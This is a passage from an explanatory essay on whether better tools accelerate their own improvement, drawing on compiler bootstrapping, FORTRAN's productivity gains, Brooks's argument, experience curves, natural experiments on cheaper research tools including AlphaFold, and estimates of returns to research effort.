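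The US defence research agency DARPA has tried to shorten the rounds of chip design. One programme, described by Kahng and colleagues, aimed to cut the design time of certain complex chips from years to months, with a hypothetical path from 130 weeks to 30. A later one, described by Kahng, aimed to produce a layout from a finished description in 24 hours with no human involvement. Developers of AI chip-design tools now share that goal. Even if a layout took only a day, people would still have to write and verify the description.

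## Compilers and programming languages: how much software has sped up software

Programmers can use a new compiler as soon as it works, even to compile its next version, whereas a new chip can take years to reach the engineers who design its successor. If short cycles were enough to make improvement in tools accelerate, progress in compilers should have accelerated long ago.

### How a compiler compiles itself

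Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates, but no compiler exists yet to translate the first version. The usual solution is called bootstrapping, which is also the name for Engelbart's plan for his laboratory.

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin did this in the early 1960s for Lisp, a language that AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used. Levin (1962), in *LISP 1.5 Programmer's Manual*, credits the two of them with the compiler and mentions an earlier one by Robert Brayton. Brayton had used assembly language, in which the programmer spells out the machine's instructions one by one, and his compiler was harder to maintain. Hart and Levin wrote theirs in Lisp. They could run it straight away because Lisp already had an interpreter, a program that carries out commands directly, though slowly, without first translating them into machine instructions.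 The procedure had four steps:

1. Write the compiler as an ordinary Lisp program.
2. Run it on the interpreter, with the compiler's own text as the program to translate.
3. Keep the result, which is the same compiler in the form of machine instructions.
4. Use this version to translate other Lisp programs, including later versions of the compiler.

The translation took about five minutes. Compiled programs, which now included the compiler itself, ran roughly 40 times as fast as they had on the interpreter.

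In *The First Lisp Compiler*, Olsen describes a program from around 1961 as the earliest surviving Lisp compiler. *The Compiler in Lisp* (1959) describes an earlier compiler, whose developers chose Lisp because it made changes easier and planned to use each version to compile the next. In the early 1950s, Corrado Böhm in Italy had already published a description of a compiler in its own language. In *Transcript of Presentation*, the IBM programmer John Backus says he considered it the first.

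### Why the gains stop

A compiler that compiles itself might seem able to improve endlessly. Suppose programmers write a new compiler whose output runs twice as fast as the old one's. They compile the new compiler with the old one, then use each resulting copy to compile the same source code again.

| Copy of the new compiler | What translated it | Its own speed | Speed of the programs it produces |
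|---|---|---|---|
| First | The old compiler | 1 | 2 |
| Second | The first copy | 2 | 2 |
| Third | The second copy | 2 | 2 |

An improved optimising compiler can speed itself up by compiling its own source code, but the gains stop at the second copy. The first copy, built by the old compiler, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. The second, built by the first, also runs fast. The third and all later copies are identical to the second, because the compiler applies a fixed set of improvements that make a program faster without changing what it does. A faster compiler applies the same set sooner. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, test for bugs by building the compiler three times in a row and comparing the last two copies. Any difference points to a bug.

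Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2008 in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which compares the self-optimising compiler to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest. The person's income rises once and then stays flat. For it to compound, they would have to keep reinvesting the interest.

He also considered an exception, a compiler that searches for improvements until it runs out of time, and so would find more if it ran faster. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and the gain rises in proportion to the amount of searching. The second pass then brings the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8 per cent. The total never exceeds 25 per cent, because each pass adds only a fifth as much as the one before.

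Further progress requires new kinds of improvement, and so far people have thought of most of them. The loop that matters is therefore the one in which better compilers and languages save programmers time, which they can use to find more improvements.

### Programmers' time: the case of FORTRAN

Before 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine or assembly language. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and that between a quarter and half of the computer's time went on debugging. Programming and debugging therefore accounted for up to three-quarters of the cost of running a centre, and cheaper computers would raise that share.

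Programs that made programming easier, called "automatic programming" systems, already existed, but they slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. Most programmers concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. Much of the delay came from arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, which computers of the time had to do in software, and this hid much of the waste elsewhere. IBM's next large scientific computer, the 704, did this arithmetic in hardware about ten times as fast, so any remaining waste would show. Backus thought that customers might well reject a compiler if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

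His group at IBM therefore spent most of its effort on efficient output and treated the design of the language, FORTRAN, as the easy part. It told customers that the compiler would take about six months, and kept giving that estimate for two years. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, put the total effort at 18 person-years over two and a half years. Alan Perlis, who led a rival project, liked to point out that one of his graduate students had written a compiler in one summer. This annoyed Backus, because the student's compiler did not have to produce efficient programs.

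In one early job, a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer guessed that writing those by hand might have taken three days, plus time for debugging. Backus and his colleagues warned that a single case chosen by a system's own developers is seldom good evidence of its value.

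*Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gives better evidence from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of its costs. A debugged machine instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. The finished programs were about as long and as fast as hand-written ones, so the saving did not come from padding them with extra instructions. On average, one FORTRAN statement replaced seven instructions. The comparison was not an experiment, and the company may have used FORTRAN for the jobs that suited it best. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, qualify the claim about speed, saying that the output usually compared well with hand-written programs if programmers built their loops with FORTRAN's DO statement, which repeats a block of commands, and did not write wasted steps into the program.

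The fourfold saving fell slightly short of the group's aim, which was to cut the work to under a fifth. It also applied only to programming and debugging, which usually made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so the total cost fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.3.

FORTRAN also opened programming to more people. One of the group's goals was to let scientists and engineers write their own programs. In April 1958, a year after the release, over half of 26 surveyed computer centres with a 704 used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By then, 265 centres with the smaller IBM 650 had also asked for a version. These figures count computer centres, so they don't show how many users could not have programmed before FORTRAN.

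Some of the new programs helped to develop computers. John Cocke of IBM used FORTRAN to simulate a control mechanism for a proposed machine, and later worked on optimising compilers. But compilers did not improve faster and faster. According to Backus, no other compiler matched the first FORTRAN compiler's handling of loops and lists of numbers until the middle and late 1960s. The original compiler for FORTRAN IV, a later version of the language, produced slower programs than the FORTRAN II compiler had. Backus had urged its developers to build two compilers, because time spent optimising a program is wasted while the programmer is still looking for mistakes. They wanted a single compiler that both worked quickly and optimised well, and ended up with a compromise.

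### Running speed and Proebsting's law

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, as a counterpart to Moore's law, that advances in compilers double computing power every 18 years, while advances in hardware double it every 18 months. He reasoned that if optimisation made a typical program four times as fast, and compiler research had been going on for about 36 years, the field had achieved two doublings in that time.

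Proebsting also suggested checking this by running standard programs with the compiler's optimisation switched on and then off. Scott (2001) did so in *On Proebsting's Law*, using a workstation from the late 1990s.

| Type of program | Average gain from optimisation | Gain per year since 1955 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (8 programs) | 3.3 times | 2.8% | About 25 years |
| Scientific (9 programs) | 8.1 times | 4.9% | About 15 years |

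Hardware was improving by about 60 per cent a year over the same period. Proebsting's figure of 18 years lies between the two results, so his law is reasonable as a rough estimate.

The figure for scientific programs is less reliable. Two of the nine programs ran about 17 times as fast, which raises the average, while the median speedup was a factor of 5.9. Scott also took the optimised scores from the manufacturer but measured the unoptimised ones with a different compiler, so part of the gap may come from the difference between compilers. On the other hand, the test may understate progress, because even with optimisation off, a modern compiler uses some methods that the earliest ones lacked.

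A bigger problem is that the test measures the total gain but not when it came, so it cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down. In 1957, the first FORTRAN compiler already produced programs that ran about as fast as hand-written ones. Much of the gain may therefore have come in the first few years. If so, progress since then has been slower than the average suggests.

Proebsting concluded that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity, advice quoted in *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper. The computer scientist William Pugh replied that the two goals are connected, since a good optimiser lets programmers use convenient features of a language without losing much speed. The history of FORTRAN supports Pugh's view. Earlier systems had also saved programmers' time, but they were expensive to use because their programs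 ran slowly.

### From seven hours to less than half a second

Programmers today often choose convenience even when it makes their programs much slower. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) measured this loss of speed in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*. They began with a short program that multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on a computer with 18 processor cores. It was written in Python, a popular language that is easy to write but slow to run, and they improved it in six steps.

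| Version | Running time | Speed compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours 6 minutes | |
| Java | 40 minutes | 10.8 times |
| C | 9 minutes | 4.4 times |
| Work shared among the 18 cores | 70 seconds | 7.8 times |
| Tables split into blocks that fit in the processor's fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 18.4 times |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.1 seconds | 3.5 times |
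| Special instructions of this kind chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 2.7 times |

The last version is almost 63,000 times as fast as the first, although both do the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. Moving from Python to C, which a compiler translates fully into machine instructions, accounts for a factor of 47, but somebody had to rewrite the program. The compiler could also supply the instructions in the sixth version, once the program was in a suitable form. The other three steps together gave a factor of nearly 400 and came from people who understood how the processor divides up work and moves data.

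Few programs have this much room for improvement. Multiplying tables of numbers is unusually regular work, and an experienced Python user would call a library that specialists have already tuned, which makes the gain available to everyone at once. The final version also reached about 40 per cent of the computer's theoretical top speed, so rewriting the same calculation could make it at most two and a half times faster on that machine. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from better software to be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns as programmers tune each type of calculation. AI systems have begun to write such tuned routines and could bring the gains sooner and to many more programs, but there would still be a limit to how much faster each program could get.

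### Brooks's argument

However good the language or fast the program, people still have to decide what the program should do. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, based his argument in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) on this point. He divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from putting a program into a form that a machine can run. The IBM 704, for instance, had three special storage cells for stepping through lists, and an assembly programmer had to plan which number went into which cell. Essential difficulties lie in working out the program's logic. Whatever the language, a payroll program has to apply every tax rule correctly, and somebody has to decide what happens when an employee moves abroad mid-month.

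Brooks argued that high-level languages such as FORTRAN had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, and that no single new development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. By Amdahl's law, removing all the remaining accidental work would achieve that only if such work took up at least nine-tenths of programmers' time. In 1986 Brooks doubted that the share was anywhere near that high, and in a 1995 follow-up essay he guessed that it was about half or less, in which case removing it all would little more than double productivity.

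The same arithmetic also shows how much of the earlier work must have been accidental. FORTRAN could cut the cost of programming to a quarter only if at least three-quarters of that cost had been accidental. Brooks credited high-level languages in general with at least a fivefold gain, which implies at least four-fifths. Gains this large leave less accidental work for later tools to remove. Suppose a job took 100 hours, 85 of them accidental, and a compiler saved 75. The job now takes 25 hours, of which only 10 are accidental. Even a perfect tool that removed those 10 would speed up the programmer by a factor of less than 1.7, compared with four for the compiler.

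One reply is that small improvements add up. David Harel argued in *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992) that somebody could have written Brooks's essay in 1952 and overlooked how far programming would come through many separate advances. Productivity that doubled every ten years would never break Brooks's limit, but it would rise sixteenfold in 40 years. This is a fair objection to pessimism about software, though the rate of growth stays constant.

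Reuse offers a way around the limit. A company that buys a finished payroll program avoids the essential work as well as the accidental, because somebody else has already worked out the tax rules. Brooks himself recommended this. The estimates from chip design also suggest that reusing blocks of circuitry raised productivity more than better tools did. However, reuse helps only with problems that somebody has already solved.

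Brooks's sum also treats the two kinds of work as separate, but one can interfere with the other. In the 1950s, researchers at IBM used FORTRAN to write a program that proved geometry theorems. They expected the program to need about 16,000 machine instructions. Backus reports that some people who used FORTRAN for work like this felt they could hardly have managed it if they'd also had to deal with the machine's details. Besides saving them hours, the compiler freed them to think about a harder problem.

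This probably matters more in the long run than the fourfold saving, but it is also the hardest effect to measure. Software grew enormously after FORTRAN, but most of that growth could have happened with only modest progress in compilers, because computers were becoming far cheaper and companies were hiring many more programmers. Researchers measured one large gain around 1957 and average gains in running speed of a few per cent a year. The growth model predicts this pattern for a loop with a low tool share. The compiler took over translation, while people supplied the ideas for each new language and optimisation method.

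A programming language's success can even slow further progress. By 1981 Backus regarded FORTRAN and its successors as weak tools that kept programmers focused on moving single numbers around in memory. He thought it unfortunate that such languages had dominated programmers' thinking for 20 years, because familiarity would make better ones harder to adopt. A replacement would need to be much more powerful and cost not much more to run, the same two requirements FORTRAN had to meet.

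### Tools that reach the essential part

Brooks's limit applies to tools that leave the essential work to people. He considered AI as a possible exception but was not impressed by the AI of 1986. He repeated a remark by the software engineer David Parnas that "automatic programming" had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than usual. This was true of FORTRAN, whose developers used the term.

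It is less true of AI systems that take a request in ordinary English, propose a design, write the program and test it. They choose data structures and suggest how to handle cases the request left out, which is essential work in Brooks's sense. The limit then depends on how much work people still do. In the example above, 25 hours of work remained after the first compiler. If people only had to spend five hours explaining what they wanted and checking the result, they would be five times as productive, three times the gain from a perfect tool for the accidental part alone. Those five hours could be hard to reduce, because Brooks thought that deciding exactly what to build was the hardest part.

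Backus had described a stronger loop in 1958, at a conference on the mechanisation of thought. He expected compilers to make it possible to write the very large experimental programs that AI research would need. He expected advances in AI, in turn, to let people request programs more easily and briefly, and get more efficient ones. The first half of this loop began within a few years, when Hart and Levin wrote their Lisp compiler for AI researchers. The second half did not begin until language models could write programs.

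## Falling prices: statistical records and natural experiments on who can take part

Compilers and design software mostly help people who already make tools, while lower prices can also bring in people who could not afford the tools before. This effect is hard to trace, but it has left long statistical records because people write down prices.

### A loop of price and demand

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls in a regular way as total production grows. His rule is now known as the experience curve, or Wright's law:

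cost = c·Q^(−w)

Q is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the first one, and w measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, 2^(−w) is 0.8 and w is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the thousandth then costs about $108 and the millionth about $12. The usual explanation is that producers learn by doing. Returns diminish because each further 20 per cent cut takes twice as many units as the last.

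The loop closes when buyers respond to the lower cost. Suppose that the price follows the cost and that yearly sales vary as price^(−ε), where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly buyers react. At ε = 2, halving the price quadruples sales. Yearly sales are also the speed at which Q rises, so with ∝ meaning "is proportional to",

dQ/dt ∝ (Q^(−w))^(−ε) = Q^(wε)

Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of cumulative output:

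growth rate ∝ Q^(wε−1)

Growth is super-exponential only if w·ε exceeds 1. At w = 0.32, this requires ε to be above about 3.1.

| ε | Rise in yearly sales when the price falls by 20% | Time each doubling of cumulative output takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60% longer |
| 2 | 56% | 28% longer |
| 3.1 | 100% | The same |
| 4 | 144% | 18% shorter |

This condition is hard to meet, because every time the price falls by a fifth, yearly sales must more than double, which means total spending on the product must rise by over 60 per cent. That can happen while a product is new and people keep finding uses for it, but spending on one product can't grow faster than incomes for ever.

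The model leaves out a lot. Firms with few competitors can keep their savings as profit instead of cutting prices, and costs can't fall below what the materials and energy cost. Sales growth slows once most people own the product. New factories take years to build, so a jump in demand may raise prices before it lowers them. Research unrelated to production also cuts costs.

Demand can also grow for outside reasons, such as rising incomes. Suppose it would grow by 5 per cent a year at a constant price. With w at 0.32 and ε at 1.5, the loop makes output grow by nearly 10 per cent a year, and the cost falls by about 3 per cent a year. Growth stays steady for as long as this outside growth in demand continues. Hiring had the same effect in the growth model.

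### The price of a calculation since 1850

Computing has one of the longest price records of any technology. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 computing devices. He set the speed of a person working by hand at 1, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds or multiplying them in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. The table converts his estimates into ordinary percentages.

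| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–2006, first decade | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1985–2006, later years | 46% | 1.1 years |

Kurzweil's chart of calculating machines showed growth speeding up from one period to the next. Nordhaus's estimates show two jumps, with four decades of slowing progress between them. The slowest decade after the war was when software began to take over steps in chip design, and the fastest decade came next. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that better tools failed to help, but computing did not accelerate steadily as computers improved. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

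Part of the second jump may come from a change in the measure, which switched in the mid-1980s from counting instructions per second to timing test programs. As a check, Nordhaus also used a set of everyday tests for personal computers. On these, performance per dollar rose by 68 per cent a year between 1992 and 2002, compared with 86 per cent on his own measure. Both rates are very fast, but the gap makes small changes between decades hard to interpret. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, updated the record to include new types of chip and cloud computing. They found that costs kept falling rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

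The early part of the record also shows that experience curves can mislead. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had made about 8,200 mechanical calculating devices by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920. That is almost seven doublings, and if costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, they should have fallen by 78 per cent. The median price of computing power fell by only 37 per cent between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939. The cost of making the machines may have followed the curve, but a clerk still had to key in every number. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk added figures six times as fast with a machine as by hand, and making the machine more cheaply could not increase that speed.

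### Does production cut costs, or does time?

The price loop works only if production itself lowers costs. Costs might instead fall by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces, which would be a general form of Moore's law. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both rules and several others on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each technology, it fitted the rules to the data before a past date and compared their forecasts with later costs.

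Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) similarly found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one law's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

The rules perform so similarly because production of nearly all the technologies grew roughly exponentially. If outside research cuts the cost of a product by 20 per cent every two years, and cumulative output also doubles every two years, a chart of cost against output shows a perfect experience curve with a 20 per cent fall per doubling, even if nobody learned anything from production. The lower cost may have caused the higher output.

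The difference matters for the loop because early purchases make a product cheaper for later buyers only if production, rather than time alone, lowers costs. The best test would be a technology whose output fell sharply for several years, since its cost would keep falling under Moore's law and nearly stop falling under Wright's. The data that Nagy and colleagues collected include few such cases.

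A statistical model that includes both learning and outside technical change doesn't solve the problem of telling them apart. Nagy and colleagues tried one proposed by Nordhaus, which fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Nordhaus showed in 2014 that separating the two is a fundamental statistical problem.

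Nagy and colleagues also tested a rule in which cost depends only on an industry's output in the current year, as it would if large factories explained everything. Its short-term forecasts were significantly worse, which suggests that experience from past production has its own effect on cost. But output in their data grew steadily, with little sign of a price loop above its threshold. Most of the series look like the example of a weak loop with growing outside demand, although the records cover only 10 to 39 years and some are too noisy to rule out a slow acceleration.

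### Counting newcomers

More sales strengthen a tool-making loop only if they pay for better tools or if some of the buyers help to make them. In the growth equation, buyers who help make tools add to the research staff. In the earlier example with a tool share of 0.3, progress slows if the staff is fixed. Growth would accelerate if better technology made tools cheaper and so drew in more researchers, with each doubling of the technology increasing the number of researchers by more than 51 per cent. This assumes that the newcomers are as productive as the existing researchers.

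Price records don't show who bought a tool or what they did with it. Economists can learn more from natural experiments, in which an outside event makes a tool cheaper for some people but not others. They compare how the two groups change. If research output rises by 30 per cent in the group with the cheaper tool and by 10 per cent in the other, they attribute the difference of 20 percentage points to the cheaper tool. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

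US universities joined BITNET, an early network that carried e-mail, at different times in the 1980s. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, combined the connection dates with articles from seven leading engineering journals. Universities collaborated more after joining, and those in the middle of the rankings gained most, largely by working more with top universities. The effect was strongest between universities in the same area, so e-mail seems to have supported personal contact instead of replacing it. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that cheaper communication let universities specialise in different parts of a project.

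A larger share of articles for mid-ranked universities doesn't necessarily mean more discovery, because leading journals publish a limited number of papers. Patents are a better test. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* used the same staggered connections and found that inventors with links to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived. The increase came from new teams and from inventions closely related to science. Corporate inventors without university links did not patent more, which makes it less likely that a general boom explains the result.

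Cheap equipment can also bring in people from other fields. After outsiders hacked Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for the company's games console, researchers could use it as a cheap substitute for specialised equipment. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, by Florenta Teodoridis, treats the hack as a sudden fall in the cost of motion sensing. Research teams had less need of motion-sensing specialists, and specialists from other fields found it easier to take part. This kind of entry may be more useful than an increase in numbers alone, because people with different knowledge are less likely to duplicate each other's work.

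However, people may stop making new tools if they have to share them cheaply. Research on genetically engineered mice, which biologists use to study disease, allows a test of this. In the late 1990s, agreements by the US National Institutes of Health made certain kinds of these mice easier for academics to obtain. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research that built on mice covered by the agreements with research on mice that were not covered.

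Research with the newly accessible mice increased significantly, mainly because scientists used them to study a wider range of topics. The published version of the study also found that new researchers entered the field and that the creation of new engineered mice did not fall. This last result matters because recursive improvement would weaken if cheap access to existing tools discouraged people from developing new ones. However, it applies to academics, who earn credit when others use their mice. A company that depends on selling mice might have reacted differently.

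### Renting computers by the hour

In early 2006, Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet. Until then, a web company had to buy enough hardware to handle heavy demand before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. The investor Marc Andreessen estimated that new companies later paid between a hundredth and a thousandth as much for each unit of computing. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compared start-ups in the sectors that benefited most, such as online shops and social networks, with start-ups in other sectors.

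In the sectors that benefited, the first round of investment shrank by 20 per cent on average. Companies that survived for at least three years still raised as much money in total as before. Cloud computing had lowered the cost of trying an idea but not of running a large business. Dropbox, for example, stored its customers' files on Amazon's machines for years and moved them to its own once it was large enough for that to save money.

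Investors nearly doubled the number of new companies they backed each year, without a matching rise in later investments. They more often chose younger and less experienced founders. More of the start-ups failed, but those that raised a second round gained nearly 20 per cent more in value between rounds than similar companies elsewhere. Ewens and colleagues conclude that many of the additional companies had a small chance of a very large success and were not simply worse businesses.

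In this case newcomers clearly gained, although investors also gave them less guidance and were less likely to join their boards. Cheap experiments also shifted investment towards products that a company could test quickly and cheaply, and the share going to complex technologies fell. Chips and factory equipment are complex technologies, so cheaper computing may have drawn investors away from some of the work that makes computing cheaper. The study measures investment, not inventions, and other changes around 2006, such as free software for building websites, may have helped the same sectors.

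### AlphaFold and the price of a protein structure

Cloud computing cut the cost of a first experiment, and AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, offered a free substitute for some experiments. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly had free access to a database of hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, which grew to more than 200 million the following year.

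The release makes a good natural experiment because its accuracy surprised the field and because the predictions added little for proteins that already had a structure from experiments. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on the others. They found no such increase in early drug development, though those results are noisy. Laboratories kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and used the predictions as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. A missing structure had been one bottleneck for drug research, but scientists still have to find out what a protein does and whether it is involved in a disease.

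AlphaFold2 is part of its own tool-making loop, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had solved, and structures they solve with its help can train its successors. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied its effect on this supply of data by comparing about 530,000 proteins according to how much of their structure it predicts with high confidence. For a protein that AlphaFold2 covers fully, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41 per cent, and follow-up work on proteins with a known structure rose by 64 per cent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures from new protein families became less common.

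The 41 per cent rise and the nearly constant total that Hill and Stein report can both be right. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, and the gap between them can widen if laboratories move from one group to the other without solving more structures overall. All such comparisons can show that a cheaper tool changed where people put their effort, but they can also make that shift look like an overall increase.

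Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI systems will have more data about familiar proteins and less about unfamiliar ones, because laboratories earn nothing from their structures' value as training data. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, are more optimistic. They tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 appeared. Other improvements in laboratory methods might also explain this change in the field-wide trend. The comparison between proteins isolates AlphaFold2's effect better, though it can't show what would have happened to the field without the tool.

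The evidence on who benefited is also mixed. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared structural biologists with other biologists. The structural biologists did not publish more papers after AlphaFold2, but their new projects received 10 per cent more citations. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited colleagues to use the tool successfully, and the citation gap between the two groups grew. The leading authors of papers on protein structures also became more experienced on average, whereas the founders of web companies had become less experienced.

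Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, reached a different conclusion by ranking universities instead of individuals. They divided 500 universities into four groups that had each produced a quarter of the papers in 17 top journals. The bottom group, of 364 universities, raised its share of structural biology papers from about 24 per cent to 30 per cent by 2023. However, most of this rise came within two years of AlphaFold's first version in 2018. That version was not accurate enough to replace experiments, and the free database did not exist yet, so something else probably caused much of the change.

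The timing fits better in other protein research, where the same group's share rose from 26 to 30 per cent after AlphaFold2. Both results could be true if the tool helped the strongest scientists at less famous universities. Still, Yu's comparison is more convincing because it follows the scientists themselves and starts from the version they could use.

Established experts did well from AlphaFold2 partly because a predicted structure is useful only to someone who knows what to ask about it. Young founders could already write the software, and cloud computing removed the need for a large purchase that had kept them out. A lower price seems to help newcomers most when money was the main thing they lacked. These studies mostly show one fall in price and one adjustment to it. None measures whether the newcomers made the next tool better or cheaper, and none comes close to showing that each doubling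 of the technology steadily brings in 51 per cent more researchers.

### Cheaper AI and dearer memory

AI has become cheaper much faster than computing ever did. In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI measured how the price of matching a given test score had changed over three years. The price of matching the language model GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across six tests and various scores, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year. The price of computing fell by a factor of about two per year in the fastest decade Nordhaus measured. The steepest falls in AI prices came in the last year of the data, so it was unclear how long they would continue.

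In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked the price per token instead of the price of a given score, and found a slower decline. That price fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. The two measures differ because the models in each class also improve, so a buyer content with last year's performance saves far more than one who always pays for the current model.

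Neither measure gives the full cost of using AI for research. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so one answer may take many more tokens. Researchers at the frontier also tend to want the best model available, which may cost more than its predecessor. Falling prices therefore mainly give people access to abilities that AI already had but that they could not afford.

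Demand from AI has made some other computing equipment more expensive. In 2026 it made memory chips scarce, which raised the prices of phones and personal computers.

The simple price loop leaves out the time manufacturers need to build new factories and learn to run them. More demand may lower the cost of memory after that, but until then it raises the price. The shortage also hinders the spread of cheap AI. People who already own a phone or laptop can use AI over the internet at falling prices, but those who still need to buy their first device must pay more for it.

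## Measured returns to research: does progress outrun its rising difficulty?

Price records show how fast a technology got cheaper, but not how much research that took. Estimating r, the returns to research effort, requires both. A fully automated loop can accelerate only if r is above 1.

### Two growth rates

In the growth model, when technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort, or equivalently the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort. Suppose a program becomes eight times as efficient while the number of people improving it grows fourfold. Efficiency has doubled three times and effort twice, so r is 1.5, and progress would accelerate if AI took over the research. If the number of people had instead grown 16-fold, or doubled four times, r would be 0.75 and progress under AI would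 slow down.

This method doesn't require separate values for λ and β, which are much harder to measure. But it can mislead when effort changes suddenly. If a company doubles its staff in January, an estimate made in June would be too low, because most of the resulting improvements come later.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In their 2017 working paper, they divided the total research spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the pay of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, so research productivity, meaning the growth rate per researcher,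 fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

For chips, r is about 5, even though the fall in research productivity might suggest a value far below 1. Over the 43 years, research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip rose roughly three-million-fold, or about 21 doublings. Research productivity falls whenever it takes more and more researchers to keep the growth rate constant, however high that rate is, but r also depends on how much the technology improved in return.

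The table converts estimates from the 2017 paper into values of r. The ranges for crops cover two versions of each estimate.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 5 |
| Sales of US listed companies | Three decades | 11.1% | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 0.16–0.26 |
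| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 0.15–0.27 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 0.14–0.22 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though diminishing returns were much weaker in chip research. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips grew so fast that companies kept expanding their research despite the falling productivity. If AI research had returns like those in crop research, even full automation would bring only a temporary burst of progress.

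Returns can also change within a field. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

The value of r for chips depends on whose research is counted. Narrower and broader measures show the industry's research effort rising between 8-fold and 26-fold, which gives an r of about 7 for the smallest increase and 4.6 for the largest. The value also depends on using transistors as the measure of progress. If a chip's usefulness for research rose only with the square root of its transistor count, r would be half as large.

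An r of 5 also seems to conflict with the history of chip design. It would put the threshold tool share at 0.2, and design software made up about a third of design costs in 2001, yet transistor counts did not accelerate. The conflict may arise partly because the estimate undercounts research effort. Bloom and colleagues divide all spending by wages, so a million dollars of computers in 2005 counts as the same effort as a million dollars of researchers' salaries, even though computers had become vastly better. If the tool share really was a third and the tools improved as fast as the chips, research effort doubled about ten times instead of four, which lowers r to about 2.2 and raises the threshold to 0.46. A tool share of a third would then have been too small for the loop to accelerate, although it would still have accelerated if machines had done all the work.

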